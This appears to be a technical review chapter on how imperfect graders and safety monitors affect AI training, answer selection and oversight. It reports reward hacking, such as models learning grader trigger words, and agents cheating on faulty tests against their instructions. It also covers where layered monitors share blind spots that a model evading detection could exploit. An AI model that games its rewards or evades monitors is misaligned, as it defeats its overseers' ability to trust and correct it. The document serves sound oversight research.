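Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Correct answers have an expected advantage of 0.97 and wrong ones −0.24, a gap of 1.2. The gap would be 2.5 with a perfect grader, so the model learns about half as fast as it would with one.

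Rad and colleagues conclude that random grading errors affect how fast a model learns but not its eventual accuracy, because the model eventually stops giving wrong answers as long as J is positive. This result requires the model to get some answers right at the start, so that training has correct answers to reinforce. It also doesn't hold if the developer penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version, as many do. The model then stops improving before it reaches perfect accuracy, and its final accuracy is lower when J is lower.

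The researchers tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt.

| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
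| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results fit the prediction about the sign of J very well. They are weaker evidence that noisy training eventually catches up, because every run stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at equal J. Rad and colleagues connect this to their analysis of late training, but that analysis implies the opposite, because in it the last wrong answers disappear more slowly when the grader makes false rejections. The σ in the formula is a better explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, the grader whose only errors are false rejections accepts few answers of any kind, so σ is small and the gap is 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the grader whose only errors are false acceptances. These figures are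 for very large groups. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, they become roughly 0.75 and 0.60, which seems about right for a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

By the same formula, the two kinds of error are equally costly when the model gets half its answers right, and false rejections cost more above that. The experiment may therefore show something about hard problems rather than about graders in general. (The calculation treats all problems as equally hard, which they were not.)

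### Whether an imperfect grader is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They reversed the test results for every answer to a random share of the problems. The average score was within one percentage point of normal training when they reversed results for up to 20% of problems, and about two points lower at 30%. The final test had only 90 problems and each setting had only a few runs, so the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

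Reversing the grades of a whole group is also a fairly mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage but keeps its size, so when 20% of groups are reversed, the correct groups outweigh them and the average update is 60% of its normal size. The best score was 89.1% when the researchers reversed the grades of 10% of whole groups, and 86.4% when they reversed the grades of 10% of individual answers. They did only two runs with individual reversals.

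Other experiments have found even more tolerance of grader errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors in this kind of training. In one, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

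But a Llama model in the same study collapsed at a 30% error rate, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though an unusual training setup may explain part of that loss.

Some models improve even when the grader is useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same maths problems from random rewards, against 29.1 points from correct ones. J was zero for the random rewards, so the theory predicts no gain. Researchers disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the model had already seen the problems. When given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems. An experiment on such a model can make almost any grader look good enough.

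Plesner and colleagues got their most worrying result when they replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 87%, close to the 90% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, so false rejections were not the main problem. The paper's title fairly describes the results with random errors, but not those with the smaller judge. The researchers did only one training run per judge and did not establish exactly what went wrong.

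### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Language-model judges tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and a model in training can learn to trigger it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using long sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is easy to check. They started with a perfect grader and added one flaw at a time.

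With the perfect grader, the trained model solved 85.6% of the sums. One flawed grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word, whether or not the sum was right, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

The first word was a programming term. To use it, the model switched to writing code it could not run and made up the output, so the reward trained it to stop doing arithmetic. The second word was a polite opening that didn't interfere with the arithmetic. The model improved for a while, but once it opened every answer that way, every answer passed, so it had nothing left to learn from.

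The grader's error rate before training is a poor predictor of this. The model seldom used the programming word at first, so the false-acceptance rate could start very low. In another comparison, a grader that accepted near misses on either side of the true answer caused only a plateau, while one that accepted them on just one side caused a collapse, even though it made strictly fewer errors.

J can't be used to predict this failure either. Both word-triggered graders accepted every correct answer, so τ was 1 and J = 1 − f could never be negative. Rad and colleagues' result, which would predict steady improvement, doesn't apply because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here, a wrong answer containing the right word received the same reward as a correct answer and was easier to write. f rises towards 1 and J falls towards zero only as the model learns to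 produce more of these answers, so J falls too late to prevent the damage.

False rejections that follow a pattern are much less harmful because the model can learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the model dropped the format and reached nearly the same accuracy. When a grader rejected every answer in English, the model switched to Chinese.

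A model exploits a flaw in its grader only if it happens to trigger the flaw often enough and is reliably rewarded for doing so. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy in these experiments tracked the product of how often the model initially used the trigger and how far above average those answers scored. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. In one study in the review, the judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase, and 94% of the model's outputs ended up as that phrase. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test in which a model trained against deliberately weakened graders while an exact grader also scored every answer. Training against a grader that accepted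 too much lowered the true score in every repetition, though the drop was not always statistically significant.

Not every false acceptance is exploitable, however. One study used programming tests that let some wrong code through. These false acceptances raised the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on other problems didn't suffer, and they did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model apparently never learned to exploit them.

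Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly make false rejections, for example by failing to match "1/2" with "0.5", while language-model judges mostly make false acceptances. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their J values are 0.90 and 0.50, but the gap in safety is probably larger, because a model being trained can learn to exploit false acceptances.

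Exceptions include rules that check only a stand-in for the real goal, which can also accept too much, and some learned graders, which reject far more than they should. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most used maths problems, and none trained agents on long tasks.

### Why the reward record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, detect exploitation by watching the rewards. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same updates, and even a complete record of every problem, answer, verdict and update is the same. Any program that reads only this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in the two worlds,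 so its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate and its J is zero.

The proof assumes that nobody has outside knowledge of which answers are correct. A person who reads the answers and understands the problems has such knowledge, so the result is a reason to read some of the answers.

Moya and colleagues also explain why exploitation can reinforce itself. Wrong answers that the grader accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so their influence grows with that share. The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make these wrong answers more or less likely, which strengthens or weakens the first effect. If the two effects sum to a positive number, wrong answers become a larger share of accepted answers, even while the average reward rises.

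Their remedy is to check whether some of the accepted answers are actually right and use the results to correct each update. In a language-model experiment where rewards had been rising while correctness fell, this made correctness rise again.

Such checks may have to be frequent. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at every tenth training step, learning was delayed instead of plateauing. To prevent collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger. At that rate, the imperfect grader replaces only half of the perfect grader's checks.

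### Selecting one answer from many

A grader can also improve results without training, by choosing among a model's answers. In rejection sampling, the model keeps writing answers until the grader accepts one. In best-of-N, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one the grader scored highest.

By Bayes' rule, an accepted answer is correct with probability

pτ / [pτ + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has only a 49% chance of being correct, because wrong answers are 19 times as common as correct ones. Accepting every correct answer would raise this to 51%, whereas accepting only 1% of wrong answers would raise it to 83%.

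Writing more answers does not get around this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that writes a fixed number of answers and submits a random one of those the grader accepts. The chance of success is the fraction above, multiplied by the chance that the grader accepts at least one answer. For the same grader and model:

| Answers written | At least one is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
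|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |

Real systems show the same gap. Given enough attempts, a Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of a set of maths problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

A strict grader can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has few attempts at each problem. Iyengar describes a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of software problems with one attempt each. Filtering its fixes through a language-model grader lowered this to 25.1%, because the grader rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. Stricter grading helps only as the number of attempts grows.

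f also depends on which model writes the answers. On a set of programming problems, basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o, presumably because a better model's mistakes are subtler. A developer who upgrades the model therefore needs to measure the grader again, because a formula with the old f would give an overly optimistic result.

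J is a less useful summary here than it is for training with random errors. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shortfall from perfect selection falls linearly as J rises, but the result assumes a fixed overall acceptance rate. A grader that accepts 85% of correct answers and no wrong ones has the same J, 0.85, as the grader in the example. All of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 49% for the example grader, but the model has to write about 24 answers on average to get one accepted, instead of 11.

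### Large budgets and the strict end of the curve

Many graders give scores, so the user can choose how strict to be. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any one question, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on p and the grader's ROC curve.

A larger budget lets the user set a stricter threshold, since the model can afford to have more answers rejected. With a very large budget, the grader accepts almost nothing, and all that matters is the ratio of τ to f at that extreme. If the ratio approaches L, accuracy approaches

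pL / (pL + 1 − p)

Best-of-N approaches the same limit because the top score among thousands of answers lies at the same extreme. If the curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of answers, but its advantage shrinks as that number grows.

Small budgets use the lenient part of the curve, where the grader rejects only the most obviously wrong answers. Performance there is weak evidence of performance at the strict end. Suppose two graders, A and B, judge a model that is right 20% of the time. At a lenient threshold, both accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. When the user makes them stricter, grader B accepts 60% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, but grader A still accepts correct answers at no more than three times the rate of wrong ones.

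| Average number of answers written | Accuracy with grader A | Accuracy with grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2.4 | 43% | 43% |
| 7.4 | 43% | 88% |

Somebody who stopped at 2.4 answers would see no difference between them. Dorner and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Even if the curve is well behaved and accuracy is still rising at the last measurement, it could improve no further or eventually reach 100%. If the curve can have any shape, accuracy might even fall to zero.

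AUROC doesn't solve this, because although it determines the accuracy of best-of-2 exactly, as p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC, it is of little use for predicting the accuracy of best-of-1,000. In the researchers' experiments on school maths problems, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small budgets but differed clearly at larger ones.

Dorner and colleagues also link selection to training. Suppose a developer trains a model on a grader's pass/fail verdicts, with a penalty for drifting from its starting version. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal trained model gives answers in the same proportions as rejection sampling. Training with the grader from the earlier example would therefore give 49% accuracy, even though that grader's J is 0.85 and Rad and colleagues would predict nearly 100%.

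Each result holds for a different kind of grader error. If errors are random, a particular wrong answer passes only 5% of the time, so its average reward is much lower than a correct answer's and the model stops giving it. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a wrong answer that passes once passes every time. It then gets as much reward as a correct answer, so the reward doesn't train the model to stop giving it.

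Selection from many answers and monitoring with few reviewers depend on opposite ends of the curve. A monitor with few reviewers can flag only the most suspicious cases, so it works well only if very few of those are good. When a grader selects from many answers, it accepts only the least suspicious ones, and very few of these can be bad if it is to select well. The table shows how the three earlier monitors, which had the same AUROC of 0.92 but different spreads of bad cases, would do at both jobs if 5% of the answers to select from are correct.

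| | Bad cases spread half as widely as good ones | Equal spreads | Bad cases spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring:** hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | 7% | 37% | 66% |
| **Selection:** accuracy when accepting 50% of correct answers | 97% | 54% | 32% |
| **Selection:** accuracy when accepting 10% of correct answers | over 99% | 91% | 29% |
| **Selection:** accuracy when accepting 1% of correct answers | over 99% | 99% | 15% |

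The monitor that is best at monitoring ranks last of the three at selecting good answers. Its selections get worse as it becomes stricter, because its scores for bad answers vary so widely that some of those answers look less suspicious than almost any good answer. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-N can deteriorate this way only when the ROC curve is not well behaved, and this monitor's curve is not. A team that has tested an overseer for either monitoring or selection should therefore test it again before using it for the other.

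## Combining several overseers

When one overseer makes too many mistakes, a developer can add another. The benefit depends on how the developer combines the verdicts and on how often the overseers make the same mistakes.

### Either-rule and both-rule

Suppose monitors A and B each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under the either-rule, the developer flags a case if at least one monitor flags it. Under the both-rule, the developer flags it only if both do.

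If the monitors' errors are independent, the share of bad cases that both A and B miss is 20% × 20% = 4%, so the either-rule catches 96%. The same multiplication gives the other rates in the table. The last column shows the hit rate monitor A would have alone if the developer set its threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, assuming equal spreads.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Monitor A alone at that false-alarm rate |
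|---|---|---|---|
| Either-rule | 96% | 9.75% | 88% |
| Both-rule | 64% | 0.25% | 37% |

Now suppose B still catches 80% of all bad cases but only 30% of those that A misses. The either-rule's hit rate falls to 80% + 30% × 20% = 86%. If the false alarms remain independent, the developer would get a higher hit rate, 88%, by switching B off and lowering A's threshold.

Monitors that share misses probably share false alarms too, which makes B more useful. The misses in this example have a correlation of 0.625, where 0 means independence and 1 means identical misses. If the false alarms are equally correlated, the either-rule's false-alarm rate is only 6.8%. Monitor A alone would have a hit rate of 84% at that false-alarm rate, so adding B raises the hit rate by two percentage points.

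Shared misses raise the both-rule's hit rate from 64% to 74%, but shared false alarms at the same correlation raise its false-alarm rate from 0.25% to 3.2%.

### Adding up the evidence

Both rules discard information, because a score far above the threshold counts no more than one just above it. If the two scores are independent among bad cases and among good ones, the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities. The likelihood ratio for the pair is then the product of the two likelihood ratios, so the logarithms add:

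ln LR = ln LR(A) + ln LR(B)

The best test flags cases whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold. For independent scores, this means adding their log-likelihood ratios and applying one threshold to the sum, which gives the highest possible hit rate at any false-alarm rate. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the combined d' is the square root of the sum of the squared individual d' values. Monitors A and B each have a d' of 2.5, which gives a combined d' of 3.5. Applying a threshold to their sum catches 99% of bad cases at the same false-alarm rate as flagging when either monitor flags, and 76% at the same rate as flagging only when both do.

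Some overseers give only a yes or a no. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* describes Chair and Varshney's optimal rule for combining independent verdicts, a weighted sum whose weights depend on each detector's error rates. A flag from either A or B multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 80/5 = 16, and a pass multiplies them by 20/95 = 0.21. One flag and one pass therefore multiply the odds by 3.4, and two flags multiply them by 256. Choosing between the either-rule and the both-rule is a choice of threshold. If one case in 1,000 is bad, the either-rule is better only when a miss does more than about 300 times as much harm as a false alarm.

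Correlated scores partly repeat each other, so adding them counts some evidence twice. If two equally good monitors have scores with correlation r among both bad and good cases, the correct combined log-likelihood ratio is the sum of their separate log-likelihood ratios divided by 1 + r. Two likelihood ratios of 10 combine to 100 if the scores are independent, about 22 if r is 0.5, and 10 if the scores are identical. At r = 0.5, the combined d' of A and B is 2.9, compared with 3.5 if their scores were independent.

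When monitors are unequal, simply adding their log-likelihood ratios can do worse than using the better monitor alone. If one has a d' of 3 and the other a d' of 1.5, again with a correlation of 0.5, the weaker monitor adds nothing and its correct weight is zero. Adding its log-likelihood ratio anyway lowers the combined d' from 3 to 2.8.

Finding the best rule for many correlated overseers is much harder. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes the general problem as intractable. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives a formula that requires the correlation within every group of two or more overseers. Nine overseers have 502 such correlations for bad cases and another 502 for good ones, far too many to estimate from most test sets.

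### Nine judges and two effective votes

A simpler approach summarises all the correlations in one number. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. The judges therefore average out their mistakes only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

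Gupta and Joshi's review mentions Kohli's finding that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026). Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. With more judges, the total approaches 1/0.39, or about 2.6, so even a hundred more with the same average correlation would add less than half a vote.

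The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although picking the best judge requires knowing the answers. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

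Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

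Newer models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

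Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective votes, a measure of how independent the judges are, from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three newer models alone reached 93.3%. A panel of independent but poor judges can still be less accurate than one good judge.

An average correlation can also miss a group of judges that tend to be wrong on the same items. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that judges with a known bias were often wrong together. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

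### A cheap first stage and an expensive second

Running several good overseers on every case is expensive, so a two-stage design runs a cheap overseer on every case and an expensive one only on the cases the first flags as suspicious.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work this way. They watch conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version from January 2026:

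1. A probe reads Claude's internal activations as Claude writes. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has to compute the activations anyway.
2. If the probe's score crosses a permissive threshold, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both sides of the conversation.
3. The system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, and blocks the answer if the average is too high.

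In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused every exchange it escalated, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals. Some of the system's refusals were presumably correct, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured a rate of 0.073%. By that comparison, which is probably fairer, refusals fell by about a third.

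The saving in computing power is clearer. The system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. Escalating only 5.5% of exchanges would explain an 18-fold saving if those exchanges are of ordinary length, and a more efficient classifier explains much of the rest. According to Anthropic, the safeguards now add about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, down from 23.7%. An earlier two-stage version, which used a small language model instead of the probe, refused slightly less traffic (0.036%) but used eight times as much computing power as the final system.

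The first stage needs a low threshold for flagging cases because the second stage reviews only the cases the first one flags. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, and the second catches 95% of the bad cases that reach it. Together they catch 93%. If the developer saved money by cutting the first stage's false-alarm rate to 1%, its hit rate would fall to 91%, assuming that scores for good and bad cases are equally spread, and the combined hit rate would fall to 86%. Even a perfect second stage could then raise the combined rate only to 91%.

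Viswanathan and Varshney prove that for two independent detectors, the best chain does at least as well as the best parallel arrangement, because the last detector can combine its own full score with the other's verdict. Their proof has the last detector examine every case, so a developer who sends it only some cases to reduce its workload loses that guarantee.

The probe also provides different evidence from the Haiku classifier. Their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more harmful answers than combining the two language models, at lower cost. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for this comparison, so the advantage may be slightly overstated.

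Testers trying to defeat the final system found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt older system. At the older system's failure rate, they would have expected about four, and would have found one or none by chance roughly 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

### Independent human and AI judgments

A panel of people and AI systems probably makes more varied mistakes than a panel of similar models. But the usual way to combine them is to show the person the AI's recommendation, so the person's judgment is no longer independent.

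*Beyond AI advice* compares this with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers applied the procedure to more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Hit rates improved in every dataset, but false-alarm rates improved in only half.

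The main reason is that people who had already formed an opinion seldom changed it. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people followed it 20% of the time. The 34% and 20% rates give a d' of about 0.4 for telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, which means a general reluctance to take advice. Even when people were given an explanation of the AI's answer, the independent procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of them involving fake hotel reviews that people alone could barely recognise.

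The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, by about 12 percentage points. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. If human and AI errors were independent, tie-breakers would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gap between 71% and 47% shows that people and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. Hiding the AI's answer from people removes its influence on them but not this shared difficulty. The procedure did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but that average could be misleading for an overseer whose worst mistakes are ones an AI judge would also make.

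The second person also adds work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-break. The researchers recombined old decisions instead of testing the procedure with people at work, who might judge differently if they knew a colleague would settle disagreements.

### The layers-of-defence argument

Developers often answer doubts about any single safeguard by pointing out that they have several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

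1. Each layer stops most bad actions.
2. A bad action does harm only if every layer fails to stop it.
3. The layers fail independently.
4. So bad actions almost never do harm.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining layers depends on whether their failures are correlated. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the layers would add no protection.

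The chance that several monitors all miss a bad action depends on the false-alarm rate allowed. Suppose ten independent monitors each have a d' of 3 and can block an action alone. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, all ten miss about one bad action in a million, but together they block nearly 10% of good ones. Lowering the combined false-alarm rate to 1% requires a rate of 0.1% for each monitor, and all ten then miss about one bad action in 500. Using several monitors is still worthwhile, but the stricter false-alarm limit makes it about 2,000 times as likely that they all miss a bad action, even though they are fully independent.

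Premise 2 is true when every layer examines every action and any layer can stop it. It fails in a two-stage design where the second stage examines only what the first flags, because a miss by either stage lets the action through. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses this design. Its second stage was added to reduce refusals and cost, and it can't catch anything the first-stage probe has passed.

Premise 3 is the weakest. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines defence in depth as several safety measures with uncorrelated failures, and warns that such measures may be hard to find. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety methods by checking each against seven general ways such methods might fail. The methods that take few extra resources and fit easily into current training, such as learning from human or AI ratings, shared almost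 all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai relied on reasoning rather than experiments, and they studied training methods rather than monitors.

Kohli's data allow a more direct test of independence. The nine judges were each wrong on about 32% of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on about 4 items in 100,000. They were all wrong on 51 in 1,000, more than a thousand times as often. Judging sentence pairs is very different from catching sabotage, but anyone who claims that a set of AI monitors is independent needs evidence that the monitors differ from these judges.

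Even a weak correlation can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that each of the ten layers misses 10% of bad actions, that 1% of bad actions defeat all ten, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. The correlation between any two layers is then only 0.09, but they all fail together once in 100 times instead of once in ten billion. The formula for effective votes gives 5.5, and 5.5 independent layers would fail together only about three times in a million. Effective votes describe how well errors average out, so they are a poor guide to how often every layer fails at once. A model that chose its actions to avoid detection would exploit the shared weakness in much more than 1% of its bad actions.

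A developer can estimate the joint miss rate by running all the layers on the same bad cases and counting how many get past every one. If none of 300 independent cases does, the joint miss rate for cases of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound is far weaker than the figure the multiplication gives, but it does not assume that the layers are independent. No realistic test could confirm a joint miss rate of one in ten billion, because that would take about 30 billion bad cases without a joint miss.

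The same test shows how much each new layer adds, measured as the share of the other layers' misses that it catches. In the example of monitors A and B, adding B raised the hit rate from 80% to 86%. Replacing B with a monitor that has a hit rate of only 50% would raise the combined rate to 90% if the new monitor's misses were independent of A's. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that researchers often favour less reliable methods over more reliable ones that fail in the same circumstances as existing safeguards.

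## Repeated observations and audits of a whole model

A developer can have several overseers judge one action, or one overseer judge many actions by the same model. An overseer that misses most bad actions may still catch a model that keeps misbehaving.

### How weak detection adds up

Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent. It misses ten bad acts in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But it also flags a harmless model at least once in ten acts with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and in 1,000 acts it is almost certain to do so.

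A developer who withdraws a model at the first alarm will therefore eventually withdraw every model. The number of alarms is a better guide. In 1,000 acts, a harmless model sets off about 10 alarms, while a model that misbehaves in one act out of ten sets off about 39 (30 hits and 9 false alarms). A developer who withdraws only models with 20 or more alarms will wrongly withdraw about 0.3% of harmless models and miss fewer than one in 1,000 of the misbehaving ones.

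Rarer misbehaviour takes many more acts to detect. A model that misbehaves in one act out of 100 sets off about 13 alarms in 1,000 acts, and chance alone often moves a harmless model's count by three. The expected gap between the two models' counts grows in proportion to the number of acts, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Separating the two models with a d' of 3 takes a little over 100 acts if the bad one misbehaves in one act out of ten, and over 10,000 if it misbehaves in one out of 100.

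### Wald's sequential test

Counting alarms over 1,000 acts means waiting for all 1,000. Checking the count early and stopping as soon as it looks high makes false accusations more likely again, because each check is another chance to make one. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s for factories that wanted to inspect as few goods as possible.

His test compares two hypotheses. Here they are that the model is harmless, with alarms on 1% of acts, and that it misbehaves in one act out of ten, with alarms on 3.9%. An alarm multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3.9/1 = 3.9, and an act without an alarm multiplies it by 96.1/99 = 0.971. In logarithms, the monitor adds 1.36 for an alarm and subtracts 0.03 otherwise. It accuses the model if the total reaches an upper bound and clears it if the total falls to a lower one:

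upper bound = ln[(1 − β)/α]

lower bound = ln[β/(1 − α)]

α is the acceptable chance of accusing a harmless model, and β is the acceptable chance of clearing a bad one. With α at 0.1% and β at 1%, the bounds are 6.9 and −4.6. The test then takes about 300 acts on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A test with a fixed number of acts would need about 750 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

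The upper bound limits false accusations even if the monitor never stops watching. For a harmless model, the average multiplier is 1% × 3.9 + 99% × 0.971 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins. Similarly, if a monitor accuses a model only when the ratio reaches 1/α, its chance of ever accusing a harmless model is at most α.

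*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents. A grader scores the agent's work after each step, and the test compares how likely that series of scores is in failed runs and in successful ones. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the practical version of the test has a weaker guarantee, which, according to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, holds only with high probability over the sample of runs used for calibration.

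A long clean record can also make the test slow to detect new misbehavior. After 1,000 acts by a harmless model, the total averages about −16. If an update then makes the model misbehave in one act out of ten, the total takes over 900 acts to reach the upper bound, about three times as long as it would from zero. The developer should restart the test at zero after every update.

### When the sum fails

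In the example, the bad model misbehaves about 30 times before Wald's test identifies it. That may be tolerable if the misbehavior is overstating progress on coding tasks. But if a single act could do irreversible harm, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server, evidence from later acts comes too late, and the monitor has only a 30% chance of catching that act.

Misses may also share a cause. If the monitor always catches three of ten kinds of bad act and never catches the other seven, a model that repeats one kind, equally likely to be any of the ten, has a 70% chance of escaping ten times in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance would be 2.8%. False alarms can share a cause too. Six independent alarms in a row raise the likelihood ratio above 1,000, but they are much weaker evidence if all six are reactions to the same harmless quirk.

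Finally, misbehaviour can cluster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The share of agents that cheated rose from 7% when they worked alone to 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

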